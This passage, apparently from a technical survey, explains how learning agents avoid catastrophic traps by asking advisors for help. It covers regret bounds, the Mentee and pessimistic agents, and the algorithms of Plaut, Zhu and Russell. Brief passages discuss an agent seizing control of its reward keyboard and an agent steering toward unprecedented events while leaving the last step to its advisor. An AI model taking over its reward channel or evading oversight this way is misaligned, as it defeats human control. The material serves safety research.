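The agent may do well even when the bound is empty. The robot with ten doors could learn a lot each time the advisor goes through one, but the bound doesn't reflect this because it counts every combination of doors as a separate hypothesis. Kosoy had no doubt that one could derive other bounds, for instance in terms of the number of states and actions, and left this for later work. So the theorem is good evidence that an agent can learn safely from a mediocre advisor, but an engineer can't use it to estimate how many times a particular robot will have to ask.

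The algorithm is also hard to run with a long list of hypotheses, since the agent has to update its belief in every hypothesis at every step and check each action against all of them. Plaut and colleagues note that computing such beliefs is intractable without strong assumptions, and that Kosoy makes one by assuming the list is finite. Her October post extends the result to an infinite list numbered 1, 2, 3 and so on. The agent's regret still goes to zero as the horizon grows, but the result gives no bound on how fast.

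Someone also has to write the list of hypotheses. This is easier than telling the agent which actions are fatal, because that person only has to make sure the true hypothesis is on the list. But each hypothesis also describes the advisor and includes the assumption that the advisor is sane. If the advisor isn't sane, an action can pass the check and still be fatal.

### Asking for trial runs

The advisor in Kosoy's setting chooses the actions. Maillard and colleagues study a different kind of help in *Active Roll-outs in MDP with Irreversible Dynamics* (2019). Their learner specifies a policy, requests a run of it, called a roll-out, and receives the resulting sequence of moves from state to state.

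A robot unsure about a corridor could ask for a roll-out of the policy "go down the corridor and turn left" and learn that it leads to a fall down a stairwell. Nobody has to know about the danger beforehand, but someone has to run the policy where a fall doesn't matter, such as in an accurate simulator or on a spare robot. Kosoy's advisor doesn't need a simulator or spare robot, but it has to know the dangers already.

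The algorithm requests roll-outs only when it needs them. In a large class of multichain MDPs, its "active regret" after $T$ steps is of order $\sqrt{T}$, and the roll-outs it requests contain on the order of $\log T$ moves altogether. At a million steps, with all constants set to 1, these rates give a regret of 1,000 points and about 14 moves, compared with about 32,000 points and 32 delegations under Kosoy's rates.

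These numbers can't be compared directly, because the two kinds of help differ and the proofs cover different worlds. The bound for roll-outs also contains a quantity that Plaut and colleagues call $\gamma^*$, which depends on the particular MDP and not on the discount factor alone, so the regret can be much larger in some worlds than in others. Maillard and colleagues tested their algorithm in a few illustrative grid worlds, where it did better than R-Max and UCRL, two standard algorithms that explore without help. That result is expected in worlds with irreversible moves, and it doesn't show how roll-outs compare with an advisor.

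Plaut and colleagues found no other earlier work that used outside help to bound regret in multichain MDPs. They describe both bounds as growing linearly with the number of states. But the number of states doesn't appear in Kosoy's theorem, and it matters only because a larger world usually needs a longer list of hypotheses. Both results require a finite number of states, so an agent that lived long enough could ask about every one.

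## How can an agent decide when to ask in a world it knows almost nothing about?

Kosoy's agent always knows which state it is in, and its advisor follows the same habits whenever the agent returns to that state. But Cohen and Hutter (2020) point out in *Pessimism About Unknown Unknowns Inspires Conservatism* that an agent in a complex world hardly ever sees exactly the same state twice. If the world also changes over time, an action that was safe for the advisor last week may not be safe today.

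Some worlds have no useful states. In an example from *Curiosity Killed or Incapacitated the Cat and the Asymptotically Optimal Agent*, the agent sees nothing and earns a reward only when it correctly labels the number of the current step "prime" or "composite". An agent that waits for a familiar situation would wait forever, although a short program can reproduce this world.

Cohen and Hutter designed two agents for worlds like these, one of them with Catt. Each agent starts by giving some probability to every world in a very broad class, and bases its decisions on its whole history. One asks the advisor when it expects to learn something, while the other asks when the advisor might do better than the agent's own worst-case estimate.

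### Asking when there is something to learn

The first agent, Mentee, comes from the same paper as the theorem that asymptotically optimal agents end up destroyed or incapacitated. Mentee works much like Inq, except that the advisor explores for it.

Mentee has beliefs about how the world works and separate beliefs about the advisor's policy. It updates its beliefs about the world after every step, but its beliefs about the advisor only when the advisor acts. When it isn't asking, it takes the action with the highest expected reward under its beliefs about the world, as AIXI does.

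To decide whether to ask, Mentee estimates how far its beliefs would shift if the advisor took the next $m$ steps. Let $w(\nu,\pi\mid h)$ be its credence, after history $h$, that the world is $\nu$ and the advisor's policy is $\pi$. If $h'$ is what happens over those $m$ steps, the information gained is

$$\mathrm{IG}(h'\mid h)=\sum_{\nu,\pi} w(\nu,\pi\mid hh')\,\log\frac{w(\nu,\pi\mid hh')}{w(\nu,\pi\mid h)} .$$

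This is zero if the beliefs stay the same, and it grows the more they change. Mentee has to decide before it sees $h'$, so it uses its current beliefs to average over what the advisor might do and how the world might respond. The average is the expected information gain, $V_m$. Suppose the advisor is about to pull a lever that Mentee believes is equally likely to always work or never work. Then $V_1$ is one bit, the information in a fair coin toss. If Mentee is 99% sure that the lever always works, $V_1$ is 0.08 bits.

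Cohen, Catt and Hutter give the example of a slot machine whose lever pays out with an unknown probability. The agent starts by considering all probabilities equally likely. The table shows what the agent would learn from one more pull if half the pulls so far have paid out.

| Pulls seen so far | Expected information from one more pull |
|---|---|
| 0 | 0.28 bits |
| 10 | 0.058 bits |
| 100 | 0.0070 bits |
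| 1,000 | 0.0007 bits |

Mentee then asks with probability

$$p_{\text{ask}}=\sum_{m=1}^{\infty}\sum_{k=0}^{m-1}\frac{1}{m^2(m+1)}\,\min\Big\{1,\;\frac{\eta}{m}\,V_m^{(k)}\Big\},$$

where $\eta$ sets how curious it is and $V_m^{(k)}$ is the gain it expected $k$ steps ago from $m$ steps of advice. Because the formula includes these earlier estimates, a period of advice that has already begun has a chance of running to its end, even though Mentee decides afresh at every step. The weights add up to 1, so the total is never more than a probability.

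Suppose Mentee has one thing left to learn, and the advisor's next action would reveal it. With $\eta=0.1$, Mentee asks on about 3% of steps if that information is worth 0.5 bits, and on about 0.3% if it is worth 0.05 bits.

### Why the asking dies out

Like Inq, Mentee has only a finite amount to learn. Consider the steps on which the one-step part of the formula alone keeps the probability of asking at 1% or more. With $\eta=0.1$, the expected gain from asking must be at least 0.2 bits on each of these steps. Since Mentee asks with probability at least 1%, it can expect to learn at least 0.002 bits per step. If it began with 10 bits of uncertainty, there can be at most 5,000 such steps on average.

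That average covers all the combinations of world and advisor that Mentee considers possible. With 1,000 equally likely combinations, or about 10 bits, the expected number of such steps in the actual combination could be up to 1,000 times higher, or 5 million. Cohen, Catt and Hutter use the same argument for every length of advice to prove that $p_{\text{ask}}$ goes to zero with probability 1. The proof is therefore of little use for estimating how soon Mentee can do without the advisor.

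The argument also requires the initial uncertainty to be finite, which it isn't in the slot-machine example. There, the information from the $n$th pull is roughly proportional to $1/n$, so the total grows without limit. Mentee's hypotheses instead form a list, with prior probabilities chosen to make the total uncertainty finite.

Once little remains to learn from the advisor, Mentee can predict accurately what would happen if the advisor took over. Its predictions about its own policy also become accurate, because it keeps seeing the results. It chooses the policy with the highest predicted value, so if the advisor's policy were clearly better, Mentee would switch. In symbols, if $\pi^M$ is Mentee's policy and $\pi^h$ the advisor's, then with probability 1

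$$\liminf_{t\to\infty}\big[V_\mu^{\pi^M}(h_{<t})-V_\mu^{\pi^h}(h_{<t})\big]\ge 0 .$$

The proof needs a limit on how far ahead Mentee looks, which ordinary discounting provides. The advisor doesn't have to be an expert. An agent can match its advisor by always asking, but then it takes up all the advisor's time and can never do better than the advisor.

### What can still go wrong when Mentee acts alone

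Like asymptotic optimality, this guarantee starts from wherever Mentee is, so it still holds after Mentee has fallen into a trap such as a stairwell. Cohen, Catt and Hutter write, "There is no guarantee of the agent's safety on the whole." Mentee's exploration is safe only if the advisor is safe, and poor generalization may still lead Mentee into a trap on a step when it acts on its own beliefs.

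Mentee keeps its beliefs about the advisor separate from its beliefs about the world, which makes this worse. Suppose it thinks an open doorway has a 60% chance of leading to a shortcut and a 40% chance of leading to a fatal drop. The advisor walks past the doorway a thousand times. Mentee learns that the advisor tends not to go through, but its beliefs about what lies behind the door don't change, because it doesn't treat the advisor's choices as evidence about the world. If its usual route is worth half the maximum reward, it will go through the door once it acts alone. Kosoy's agent would learn about the world from the same thousand steps, since each of its hypotheses describes a world together with a sane advisor for that world.

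Cohen, Catt and Hutter compare the arrangement to childhood. Parents try to keep a child's surroundings safe enough that she can recover from her mistakes, which might include a broken arm but not a broken neck. By the time they stop watching, her beliefs should be accurate enough that she never misjudges an unknown danger. Mentee has to meet the same standard once it stops asking, but the theorem does not show that it will.

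### An early test on a grid

The paper's experiment, which Catt considers his main contribution to the paper, tested Mentee on the kind of grid where Thompson sampling, BayesExp and Inq all fell into traps. The grid had 10 by 10 cells, each with a 0.2 probability of containing a trap. An agent that entered a trap received a reward of −30 on every step from then on. Dispensers at least five moves from the start gave a reward of 1 with probability 0.75. The advisor knew where the traps were and avoided them, but otherwise moved at random.

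Over 20 runs, Mentee earned more reward on average than those three agents and its advisor. It asked its advisor on 6.7% of steps, plus or minus 2.5 percentage points.

These results show that a version of Mentee can run on an ordinary computer and do better than a safe but aimless advisor. The comparison with the other three agents is less informative, because only Mentee had access to someone who knew where the traps were. The main results come from one random seed, though Cohen, Catt and Hutter report similar results with several other seeds.

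The grid was also much simpler than the worlds the theorem covers. Mentee knew that each cell was empty, a wall, a dispenser or a trap. It considered $15^{100}$ possible advisors, but the computation was manageable because it could handle each cell separately. It planned only six steps ahead, using 1,200 simulated samples.

The large penalty also made the task easier. Mentee initially gave each cell a one in four chance of being a trap. With a reward of −30 per step in a trap and an average of 0.75 elsewhere, an agent with those beliefs should refuse to enter an unknown cell on its own. The experiment therefore hardly tests the danger the paper warns about, which is an agent that wrongly believes an untried action is safe.

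Mentee also wasted some steps because its probability of asking fell slowly and its approximate planner was slow to bring it back each time the advisor wandered away from a dispenser. Catt lists as an open problem how the computability of the full version of Mentee compares with that of AIXI, which no program can compute exactly. Mentee may be even less computable, depending on which advisor policies it considers.

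### Planning for the worst plausible world

The second agent is cautious when it acts alone. Cohen and Hutter call it the pessimistic agent. It ranks its hypotheses about the world by probability and takes them from the top until they cover more than a chosen share $\beta$ of its belief. Then it follows the policy whose worst result in this set is best:

$$\pi^\beta=\arg\max_{\pi}\;\min_{\nu\in\mathcal{M}^\beta}V_\nu^\pi(h_{<t}),$$

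where $\mathcal{M}^\beta$ is the set of hypotheses it has kept.

Suppose a robot can take its usual corridor, worth 0.6 in any world, or an untried shortcut. It gives 70% probability to a world where the shortcut is worth 0.9, 26% to one where it is worth 0.7, and 4% to one where the floor collapses and the shortcut is worth 0. A Bayes-optimal robot would take the shortcut because the shortcut's expected value is about 0.81. The pessimistic robot's choice depends on $\beta$.

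| $\beta$ | Hypotheses kept | Worst value, corridor | Worst value, shortcut | Choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.50 | The first | 0.6 | 0.9 | Shortcut |
| 0.95 | The first two | 0.6 | 0.7 | Shortcut |
| 0.97 | All three | 0.6 | 0 | Corridor |

At 0.95, the robot ignores the collapse altogether. At 0.97, the collapse alone determines the value of the shortcut, as if it were certain.

A robot this cautious would learn very little alone, so it needs a rule for asking. At each step it samples one hypothesis about the world and one about the advisor, according to their current probabilities, and works out what that advisor would earn in that world. It asks if the advisor would beat the robot's worst-case value by more than a random positive amount, which Cohen and Hutter suggest drawing uniformly between 0 and 2. If the robot's worst-case value is 0.6 and the sampled advisor would earn 0.8, the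 robot asks with probability 10%. If the advisor would earn 0.6 or less, it doesn't ask.

The robot also asks whenever its worst-case value is 0, meaning that each of its plans would be worthless in at least one plausible world. To keep this from happening forever, Cohen and Hutter assume that real rewards always stay above some small positive amount.

Like Mentee, the pessimistic agent ends up doing at least as well as its advisor would from the same position, and its probability of asking goes to zero. As evidence accumulates, each hypothesis either comes to match the true world in its predictions of what the agent will see or loses its probability. The worst-case value of the agent's policy among the top hypotheses therefore approaches the policy's true value. Cohen and Hutter give no bound on how long this takes, and they knew of no such performance bound for any agent in worlds this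 general.

### Never being the first to do something

The main safety result concerns events that have never happened before. An event here is anything a program can recognize from the history and the next action, within the time and memory limits the designer sets. It could be "the robot drives onto the stairs" or something nobody has thought of.

The proof uses a mimic world like the one in the lever argument, except that this one threatens hell instead of promising heaven.

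1. For an event $E$, construct a world that behaves exactly like the real one until $E$ happens and gives a reward of 0 forever afterwards.
2. A program can reproduce this world if it can reproduce the real one and recognize $E$. The agent's class includes both worlds, so the agent gives the mimic some probability from the start.
3. As with the dogmatic prior, no evidence can favor one world over the other until $E$ happens, so the ratio of their probabilities stays at its initial value, $c_E$.
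4. If $\beta$ is close enough to 1, the mimic always stays in the set of hypotheses that the agent keeps. Any plan that causes $E$ right away then has a worst-case value of 0.
5. The agent therefore picks a plan that doesn't cause $E$. If every plan has a worst-case value of 0, it asks the advisor.

Over the agent's whole life, the probability that it never causes $E$ for the first time by its own action is at least

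$$1-\frac{1-\beta}{c_E\,w(\mu)},$$

where $w(\mu)$ is its initial credence in the true world. For suitable events, it follows that a sufficiently pessimistic agent will probably never take an action that the advisor would never take.

The agent doesn't need a description of the event, whereas SafeMDP needs a measurement of safety and a constrained MDP needs a cost signal. But the agent may have to be extremely pessimistic. Suppose it starts with 1% credence in the true world, and its prior halves a world's probability for every extra bit needed to describe it. The table shows how much of its belief the agent can ignore while keeping its chance of causing the event at or below 1%.

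| Extra bits needed to describe the event | Share of belief it can ignore ($1-\beta$) |
|---|---|
| 10 | 1 in 10 million |
| 20 | 1 in 10 billion |
| 50 | 1 in $10^{19}$ |

Cohen and Hutter note that the factor $w(\mu)$ is less of a problem than it looks, because the agent can begin by watching the advisor. If this raises its credence in the true world to 50%, it can ignore 50 times as much. But watching doesn't change $c_E$, which stays fixed until the event happens, and a designer can't calculate $c_E$ for an event that nobody has described. For any given event, some value of $\beta$ is high enough, but the theorem doesn't specify that value.

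Because of the word "first", the theorem no longer guarantees that the robot will stay off the lawn once the advisor has driven it across. The advisor can also cause the event, and an example in the paper shows how this may happen even with an advisor who would rarely do so alone.

In the example, the advisor tosses a fair coin to choose between heads, which pays 1, and tails, which pays 1/2. Whatever the value of $\beta$, the pessimistic agent ends up choosing heads more than half the time. An observer of the choices will then become 99% certain that they don't come from a fair coin, which would probably never happen if the advisor made every choice. Cohen and Hutter use this to show that a highly pessimistic agent doesn't become a copy of its advisor. But the observer reaching 99% certainty is itself an unprecedented event. For both results to hold when $\beta$ is very high, the advisor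 must usually make the final choice that convinces the observer. So the agent can move step by step towards an unprecedented event and leave the last step to the advisor.

### What pessimism costs

In the corridor example, the robot gives up an expected 0.21 points per step to avoid a 4% chance of collapse. That may be worthwhile, but the robot would also refuse if the chance were one in a million and $\beta$ were high enough to include that possibility. The theorem applies to good events as well as bad ones, so the agent probably won't be the first to do anything useful that the designer's class of programs can recognize.

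The advisor limits this loss. If the advisor takes the shortcut and the floor holds, the agent can rule out the world in which the floor collapses and then use the shortcut itself. The agent still misses any opportunity that the advisor never takes.

The formal result is that the agent eventually performs at least as well as its advisor. Cohen and Hutter expect it to outperform a human advisor, because people often fail to exploit patterns that their own observations make 99% certain. They acknowledge that this argument is informal. They also mention experiments from 2003 in which planning for the very worst case did more harm than good, though in much simpler worlds.

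Cohen and Hutter hope that pessimism would also keep an agent from seizing control of its own reward. Suppose an operator types each reward at a keyboard. The agent's experience fits two hypotheses equally well: the reward is whatever someone types, or it is how satisfied the operators are. A Bayes-optimal agent could benefit from taking over the keyboard to find out which is right. A pessimistic agent that keeps both hypotheses would value the takeover according to the second, under which it is presumably worth very little. Cohen and Hutter offer this only as motivation, and add that a reassuring argument needs more rigor than a worrying one.

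The approximate algorithm requires too much computation to be practical because it considers every possible sequence of events up to its planning horizon. With a discount factor of 0.99 and an accuracy of 0.01, the horizon is about 460 steps, so an agent with four actions has more than $10^{275}$ possible action sequences.

### Later versions, to 2026

A later idea applies pessimism to the agent's beliefs about the advisor. A common way to restrain an agent is to penalize it for departing from a model that imitates a trusted person. If the person would never take some action, an exact model gives it probability zero, so the penalty for taking it is infinite. But a Bayesian imitator that is 1% unsure might give the action a probability of 0.005. The penalty is then finite, and an agent that expects enough reward will take the action anyway.

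*RL, but don't do anything I wouldn't do* (2024) considers a pessimistic imitator, which gives each action the lowest probability that any plausible model of the person gives it. These probabilities may add up to less than 1, and the agent asks for help with the remaining probability. If one plausible model gives a probability of 0.7 to going left, 0.3 to going straight on and 0 to taking the stairwell, and another gives them 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2, the imitator uses 0.5, 0.3 and 0, and asks for help the other 20% of the time. The paper sums up the ordinary imitator's rule as "Don't do anything [that you know] I would never do" and the pessimistic one's as "Don't do anything I might never do".

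Ebtekar and Cohen return to the full problem in *Golden Handcuffs make safer AI agents*. Their agent maximizes ordinary expected reward and doesn't search for the worst case. Real rewards lie between 0 and 1, but the agent's prior also allows a large negative reward, $-L$. An agent that has learned to expect 0.8 per step can gain at most 0.2 per step from a new scheme. If failure meant a reward of 0 forever, the agent would accept up to a 20% risk of failure. If failure meant $-L$ forever, with $L=100$, it would accept no more than about 0.2%.

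The agent hands control to an advisor for one step whenever its expected value falls to −1 or below. It also follows a randomly chosen advisor for longer periods, which start with probability $t^{-1/3}$ at step $t$ and last $\ln t/(6(1-\gamma))$ steps. Ebtekar and Cohen prove that the number of steps on which the agent falls noticeably short of its best advisor grows more slowly than $T^{2/3+\epsilon}$, for any small positive $\epsilon$. Cohen and Hutter proved no such rate and allowed only one advisor. Both results compare the agent with an advisor starting from the agent's current position.

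The advisors' share of the work shrinks very slowly. With a discount factor of 0.99, the random periods alone give these figures:

| Step | Chance that a period starts | Length of a period | Share of steps with an advisor |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 10% | 115 | 93% |
| 1 million | 1% | 230 | 70% |
| 1 billion | 0.1% | 345 | 26% |
| 1 trillion | 0.01% | 461 | 4% |

Ebtekar and Cohen's safety result is also about precedent. They prove that the agent's own policy never triggers a sufficiently simple event before an advisor does. They measure how novel a moment is by the length of the shortest program that scans the history and stops exactly there. A short program can find the first time the floor sensor reads zero, but finding an unremarkable moment in the middle of a long run takes a longer one. Unlike the earlier bound, theirs doesn't get worse when the world is complicated.

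All these guarantees assume ideal Bayesian predictions, which no real system can make. In *Approximate Universal Prediction under Interaction*, Suwandi (2026) asks what happens when the predictions come from a trained model instead. The model may be accurate on average over its training data and still be wrong about situations that the data rarely covers. An agent that plans with the model tends to seek out the situations where the model's predictions are too optimistic.

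Suppose the model's average error in training is $\eta$ bits per episode, and total reward lies between 0 and 1. Suwandi proves that the error in a policy's predicted value is at most

$$\delta(c)+\sqrt{\tfrac{\ln 2}{2}\,c\,\eta},$$

where $\delta(c)$ is the probability that the policy enters a situation more than $c$ times as common under that policy as in training. With $\eta=0.001$ and $c=10$, the second term is 0.06. With $c=1{,}000$, it is 0.59, which leaves little of the prediction to rely on. If the training data contains no examples of a trap, the chance of entering it counts in full towards $\delta(c)$, however low the average error is.

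Suwandi also works out how large a safety margin an approximate agent needs to ask for help whenever the ideal agent would. A counterexample in the paper shows that even perfect agreement about when to ask isn't enough. At a junction, for instance, both agents might decide they don't need help, but then the ideal one takes the corridor and the approximate one takes the stairs.

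## How can an agent need less help over time when no situation repeats exactly?

If a delivery robot asked its advisor about every new situation, it would never stop asking. To need less help, it has to reuse what the advisor did in one situation when it meets a similar one.

The pessimistic agent and its relatives do this through beliefs about entire worlds, which take far too much computation. Plaut, Zhu and Russell replaced those beliefs with a measure of distance in *Avoiding Catastrophe in Online Learning by Asking for Help* (ICML 2025). Their agent asks for help when its situation is too far from any in which the advisor has already shown it what to do. Plaut and colleagues later proved that such an agent can also earn nearly as much reward as its advisor in worlds with traps and infinitely many states (Journal of Machine Learning Research, 2026). The share of steps on which it asks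 for help still goes to zero.

### When the only goal is to avoid catastrophe

The 2025 model leaves out reward. At each step $t$, the agent sees a state $s_t$ and either chooses an action or asks the advisor, who shows it what to do. The payoff $\mu_t(s_t,a_t)$ is the probability of avoiding catastrophe at that step, given that none has happened yet. The probability of avoiding catastrophe over all $T$ steps is therefore the product of the payoffs.

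The agent never sees these payoffs. In real life we see whether a catastrophe happened, not how likely it was, although Plaut, Zhu and Russell acknowledge that people may sometimes notice a close call. Everything the agent learns about danger comes from the advisor.

If $\pi^{\mathrm{adv}}$ is the advisor's policy, Plaut, Zhu and Russell define the agent's regret as

$$R_T=\mathbb{E}\Big[\log\prod_{t=1}^{T}\mu_t\big(s_t,\pi^{\mathrm{adv}}(s_t)\big)-\log\prod_{t=1}^{T}\mu_t(s_t,a_t)\Big].$$

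If the advisor is perfectly safe, a regret of 0.05 corresponds to a survival chance of about 95%. When the risks are small, this regret is close to the sum, over all steps, of how much the agent's action raises the chance of catastrophe compared with the advisor's.

Having the average regret per step go to zero was enough for reward, but it isn't enough for catastrophes, because a single catastrophe can end everything. Suppose the advisor is perfectly safe and the agent runs a small extra risk on every step. The table shows the agent's chance of surviving all $T$ steps.

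| Extra risk per step | $T$ = 10,000 | $T$ = 1 million | $T$ = 100 million |
|---|---|---|---|
| $1/\sqrt{T}$ | practically 0 | practically 0 | practically 0 |
| $1/T$ | 37% | 37% | 37% |
| $1/T^{5/4}$ | 90% | 97% | 99% |

The average risk per step goes to zero in every row, but the total risk goes to zero only when the risk per step is $1/T^{5/4}$. With a risk of $1/\sqrt{T}$ per step, the total is $\sqrt{T}$, and the agent is almost certain to be destroyed.

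The total risk is smaller for an agent designed to run longer, although no single agent's total can shrink as it runs, since each step can only add risk. A designer who expects 100 million steps builds a more careful agent than a designer who expects 10,000. The more careful agent takes less risk on every step, enough to make its total smaller despite the extra steps.

### What counts as similar

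To reuse the advisor's answers, the agent needs some assurance that they still apply a short distance away. The assumption of local generalization provides it. There must be a number $L$ such that, for all states $s$ and $s'$ and every step $t$,

$$\big|\mu_t\big(s,\pi^{\mathrm{adv}}(s)\big)-\mu_t\big(s,\pi^{\mathrm{adv}}(s')\big)\big|\;\le\;L\,\|s-s'\| .$$

The left side compares two actions in the same state $s$, the one the advisor would take there and the one the advisor would take in $s'$. The right side is $L$ times the distance between the two states. If $L$ is 0.1 per meter and the advisor drove straight on at a spot half a meter away, driving straight on here lowers the chance of avoiding a catastrophe by at most 5 percentage points.

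The distance can also be non-physical, as in Plaut and colleagues' example of a spot on an X-ray. A 3 mm spot and a 3.1 mm spot probably carry a similar risk of cancer if their density and location are similar, so a doctor's decision about one is a good guide to the other. But if the risk jumps above 3 mm, the assumption may fail for a description that treats size as a single number. A better description would place the two spots far apart because they differ medically.

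SafeMDP, the algorithm from the Mars example, also relied on similarity, but it needed safety measurements and the value of $L$. This agent needs neither and only has to compute the distance from its state to the nearest relevant state in which it has asked for help. If the advisor always takes the safest action, and the safety of each action changes by at most $L$ per unit of distance, local generalization holds with constant $2L$.

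The assumption still depends on knowing the dangers, because someone, or some earlier training, has to know that 3 mm matters to produce a description in which 3 mm and 3.1 mm are far apart. Sudden dangers also make $L$ large. Suppose the advisor drives forward 10 cm from the edge of a stairwell but turns away at the edge, where moving forward would be fatal. At the edge, driving forward instead of turning away lowers the payoff from 1 to 0. The two positions are only 0.1 meters apart, so $L$ must be at least 10 per meter. The theorem still applies, but its regret bound grows in proportion to $L$.

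### Two cases in which asking rarely is not safe

Without local generalization, an agent that asks for help on a vanishing share of steps cannot avoid catastrophe, even if its advisor follows a very simple policy. Suppose that on each of a million steps, a robot is placed at a random spot in a corridor with 10,000 equal sections. The advisor turns in one section and drives straight in all the others, and any deviation from this is fatal. The robot knows all this except which section requires the turn.

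If the robot asks 1,000 times, there is a 90% chance that it never asks in the special section, though it will land there about 100 times. If it drives straight in every section it hasn't asked about, its first unassisted visit to the special one destroys it. If it instead guesses and turns in one of the remaining 9,000 sections, it has a 1 in 9,000 chance of choosing the right one. The robot therefore has about a 90% chance of destruction, while the advisor has none. Plaut, Zhu and Russell let the number of sections grow faster than the number of questions but more slowly than the number of steps, so the chance of catastrophe approaches 100%.

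Local generalization prevents this by limiting the harm of a wrong action near a place where it would have been right. But it isn't enough if the advisor's policy can be arbitrarily complicated. Suppose the same corridor has total length 1, $L=1$, and a coin toss decides in each section whether turning or driving on is safe. A wrong action is harmless at the ends of a section and adds a risk of 1 in 20,000 in the middle, or 1 in 40,000 on average. A robot that asks once in each of 1,000 sections has to guess in the other 9,000. It is wrong on about 450,000 steps, and the added risks sum to about 11. Its chance of survival is roughly 1 in 77,000, again with a perfectly safe advisor. Knowing $L$ and the whole sequence of states in advance would not help.

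The advisor's policy therefore has to be predictable from a limited number of examples. The two papers use two standard measures of this for a class of policies:

- The VC dimension is the largest number of states on which the policies in the class can produce every possible combination of two actions. For policies of the form "turn back if the slope exceeds some limit", it is 1, because no such policy turns back on a gentle slope and drives on up a steeper one.
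- The Littlestone dimension is the number of mistakes that an opponent can force on the best possible predictor by choosing the states one at a time. For slope limits it is infinite. The opponent always picks a slope halfway between the steepest one known to be acceptable and the gentlest one known to be too steep, so either prediction can turn out wrong.

The guarantees hold if the advisor's policy belongs to a class with finite Littlestone dimension. A finite VC dimension is enough if the states are also "smooth", which means that chance spreads them out so that an opponent can't choose them precisely. Formally, no set of states may be more than $1/\sigma$ times as likely as it is under some fixed reference distribution. A robot that always moves exactly where it planned will usually fail this condition on a continuous floor, so it would need an advisor whose policy class has finite Littlestone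 dimension.

Ordinary online learning, where mistakes are never catastrophic, works under the same conditions. *Avoiding Catastrophe in Online Learning by Asking for Help* concludes more generally that if an agent can learn a class of policies in that setting, it can also learn the class when mistakes may be catastrophic, provided that it can ask for help and transfer what it learns to similar states.

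### The algorithm

The agent combines a predictor of the advisor's actions with a check on how familiar the state is. At each step, it does the following.

1. It observes its state and predicts the advisor's action there.
2. Among the states in which it has asked because they were unfamiliar, it finds the nearest one where the advisor took that same action.
3. If that state is further away than a threshold $\varepsilon$, or if there is no such state, the agent asks. It takes the action the advisor shows it and adds the state and the action to its records.
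4. Otherwise it takes the predicted action.
5. On a small random share of steps, it asks the advisor even if the state is familiar, and uses the answer to improve the predictor.

In one version, the predictor gives a weight to each policy the advisor might be following. It then picks an action at random, with each action's probability proportional to the total weight of the policies that select it. After a random check, it divides the weight of every policy that was wrong by about 2.7 and rescales the rest.

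Suppose the threshold is half a meter. The advisor drove straight on at the 2-meter mark of a corridor and turned at the 3-meter mark, and the robot is now at 2.6 meters. If the robot predicts "turn", it turns, because the advisor turned 0.4 meters away. If it predicts "straight on", it asks for help, because the nearest place the advisor drove straight on is 0.6 meters away. At exactly 2.5 meters, it would act on either prediction. One of them may be wrong, but by local generalization the extra risk is at most $0.5L$.

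The agent needs both a good predictor and the distance check. A good predictor makes few mistakes, but any of them could be fatal. The distance check limits the extra risk from each mistake to $L\varepsilon$, but an agent that relied on it alone might make a small mistake on almost every step. With both, the total extra risk is at most $L\varepsilon$ times the number of mistakes.

The random checks exist only to train the predictor. In the version that Plaut and colleagues analyze, the agent takes its predicted action on those steps even if the advisor has just shown it a different one. A practical agent would presumably take the advisor's action instead, but the proof holds even if it doesn't.

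### Three reductions, from prediction to reward

Plaut, Zhu and Russell ended their paper by asking whether an agent with only one attempt in a non-communicating MDP could keep both its regret and the number of questions it asks sublinear. The 2026 paper proves that it can under the conditions above. The proof consists of three reductions, each of which turns a guarantee for an easier problem into one for a harder problem.

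To illustrate each reduction, suppose a robot has two actions, its states lie on a line of length 1, and $L = 1$. The robot will run for a million steps and knows that the advisor follows one of 32 policies.

**From constant feedback to occasional feedback.** Suppose the robot learns the right answer after every prediction. If it predicts by majority vote among the policies it hasn't ruled out, each mistake eliminates at least half of them, so it makes at most 5 mistakes. If it instead checks its predictions only at random steps, about 31,600 times in a million, it checks once every 31.6 steps on average. These checks are a fair sample of all steps, so the robot can expect at most about 31.6 times as many mistakes, or 158. In general, if a learner with constant feedback makes at most $R(k)$ mistakes in $k$ steps, one that makes $k$ random checks in $T$ steps can expect at most $\frac{T}{k}R(k)$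 mistakes.

**The distance check limits the risk from each mistake.** Next, the robot adds the distance check with a threshold of 0.001. Each of its 158 mistakes now adds a risk of at most 0.001, for a total extra risk of at most 0.158. The check also adds questions. Apart from those where the prediction was wrong, any two added questions that lead to the same action must be more than 0.001 apart, so the line has room for only about 1,000 of them per action. Including the random checks, the robot asks at most about 34,000 times.

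The last reduction leaves the algorithm unchanged. It shows that if an agent's total extra risk in the catastrophe model is small enough, the same agent earns nearly as much reward as its advisor in an MDP with traps.

This is because we can let the payoff be the probability that the next state is in any set we choose, such as the states where the robot is upright. The agent never observes payoffs, so its behavior doesn't depend on which one we choose, and the limit on the total extra risk applies to every payoff that satisfies local generalization. So at every time $t$, the agent's probability of being in any given set of states differs from the advisor's by at most that limit, which is 0.158 in the example.

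In an MDP, local generalization has to apply to the next state. Copying what the advisor would do in a nearby state may change the probability of landing in any set of next states by at most $L$ times the distance between the two states.

Plaut and colleagues then split the regret into two parts. Let $s_t^{\mathrm{adv}}$ be the states the advisor would pass through if it had acted alone from the same start. The regret is

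$$\underbrace{\mathbb{E}\sum_{t=1}^{T}\Big[r\big(s_t^{\mathrm{adv}},\pi^{\mathrm{adv}}(s_t^{\mathrm{adv}})\big)-r\big(s_t,\pi^{\mathrm{adv}}(s_t)\big)\Big]}_{\text{due to states}}+\underbrace{\mathbb{E}\sum_{t=1}^{T}\Big[r\big(s_t,\pi^{\mathrm{adv}}(s_t)\big)-r(s_t,a_t)\Big]}_{\text{due to actions}} .$$

Part of the agent's loss comes from reaching worse states than the advisor would, and the rest comes from taking worse actions than the advisor would in the states the agent reaches.

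The earlier robot that drove into a stairwell on its fifth step had a regret of 996 over 1,000 steps. One point of that regret is due to actions, because at the top of the stairs the advisor would have earned 1 and the robot earned 0. The other 995 points are due to states, because the robot spent the remaining steps at the bottom of the stairs, where the advisor couldn't have earned anything either.

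If the total extra risk is $\rho$, the agent loses an average of at most $\rho$ per step by being in worse states, which makes at most $T\rho$ altogether. If the rewards also satisfy local generalization, the part due to actions adds at most $\rho$, so

$$\text{regret}\;\le\;(T+1)\,\rho .$$

If the rewards don't satisfy it, the loss due to actions is at most one point per mistake. Either way, $\rho$ itself has to go to zero, since a constant 5% chance of being stuck in a bad place loses 5% of all reward, however long the agent runs.

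The next table continues the example with the 32 policies and shows upper limits on expected values.

| Steps | Share of steps with a question | Mistakes | Harm per mistake | Total extra risk | Share of reward lost |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 million | 3.4% | 158 | 0.001 | 0.16 | 16% |
| 100 million | 1.0% | 500 | 0.0001 | 0.05 | 5% |
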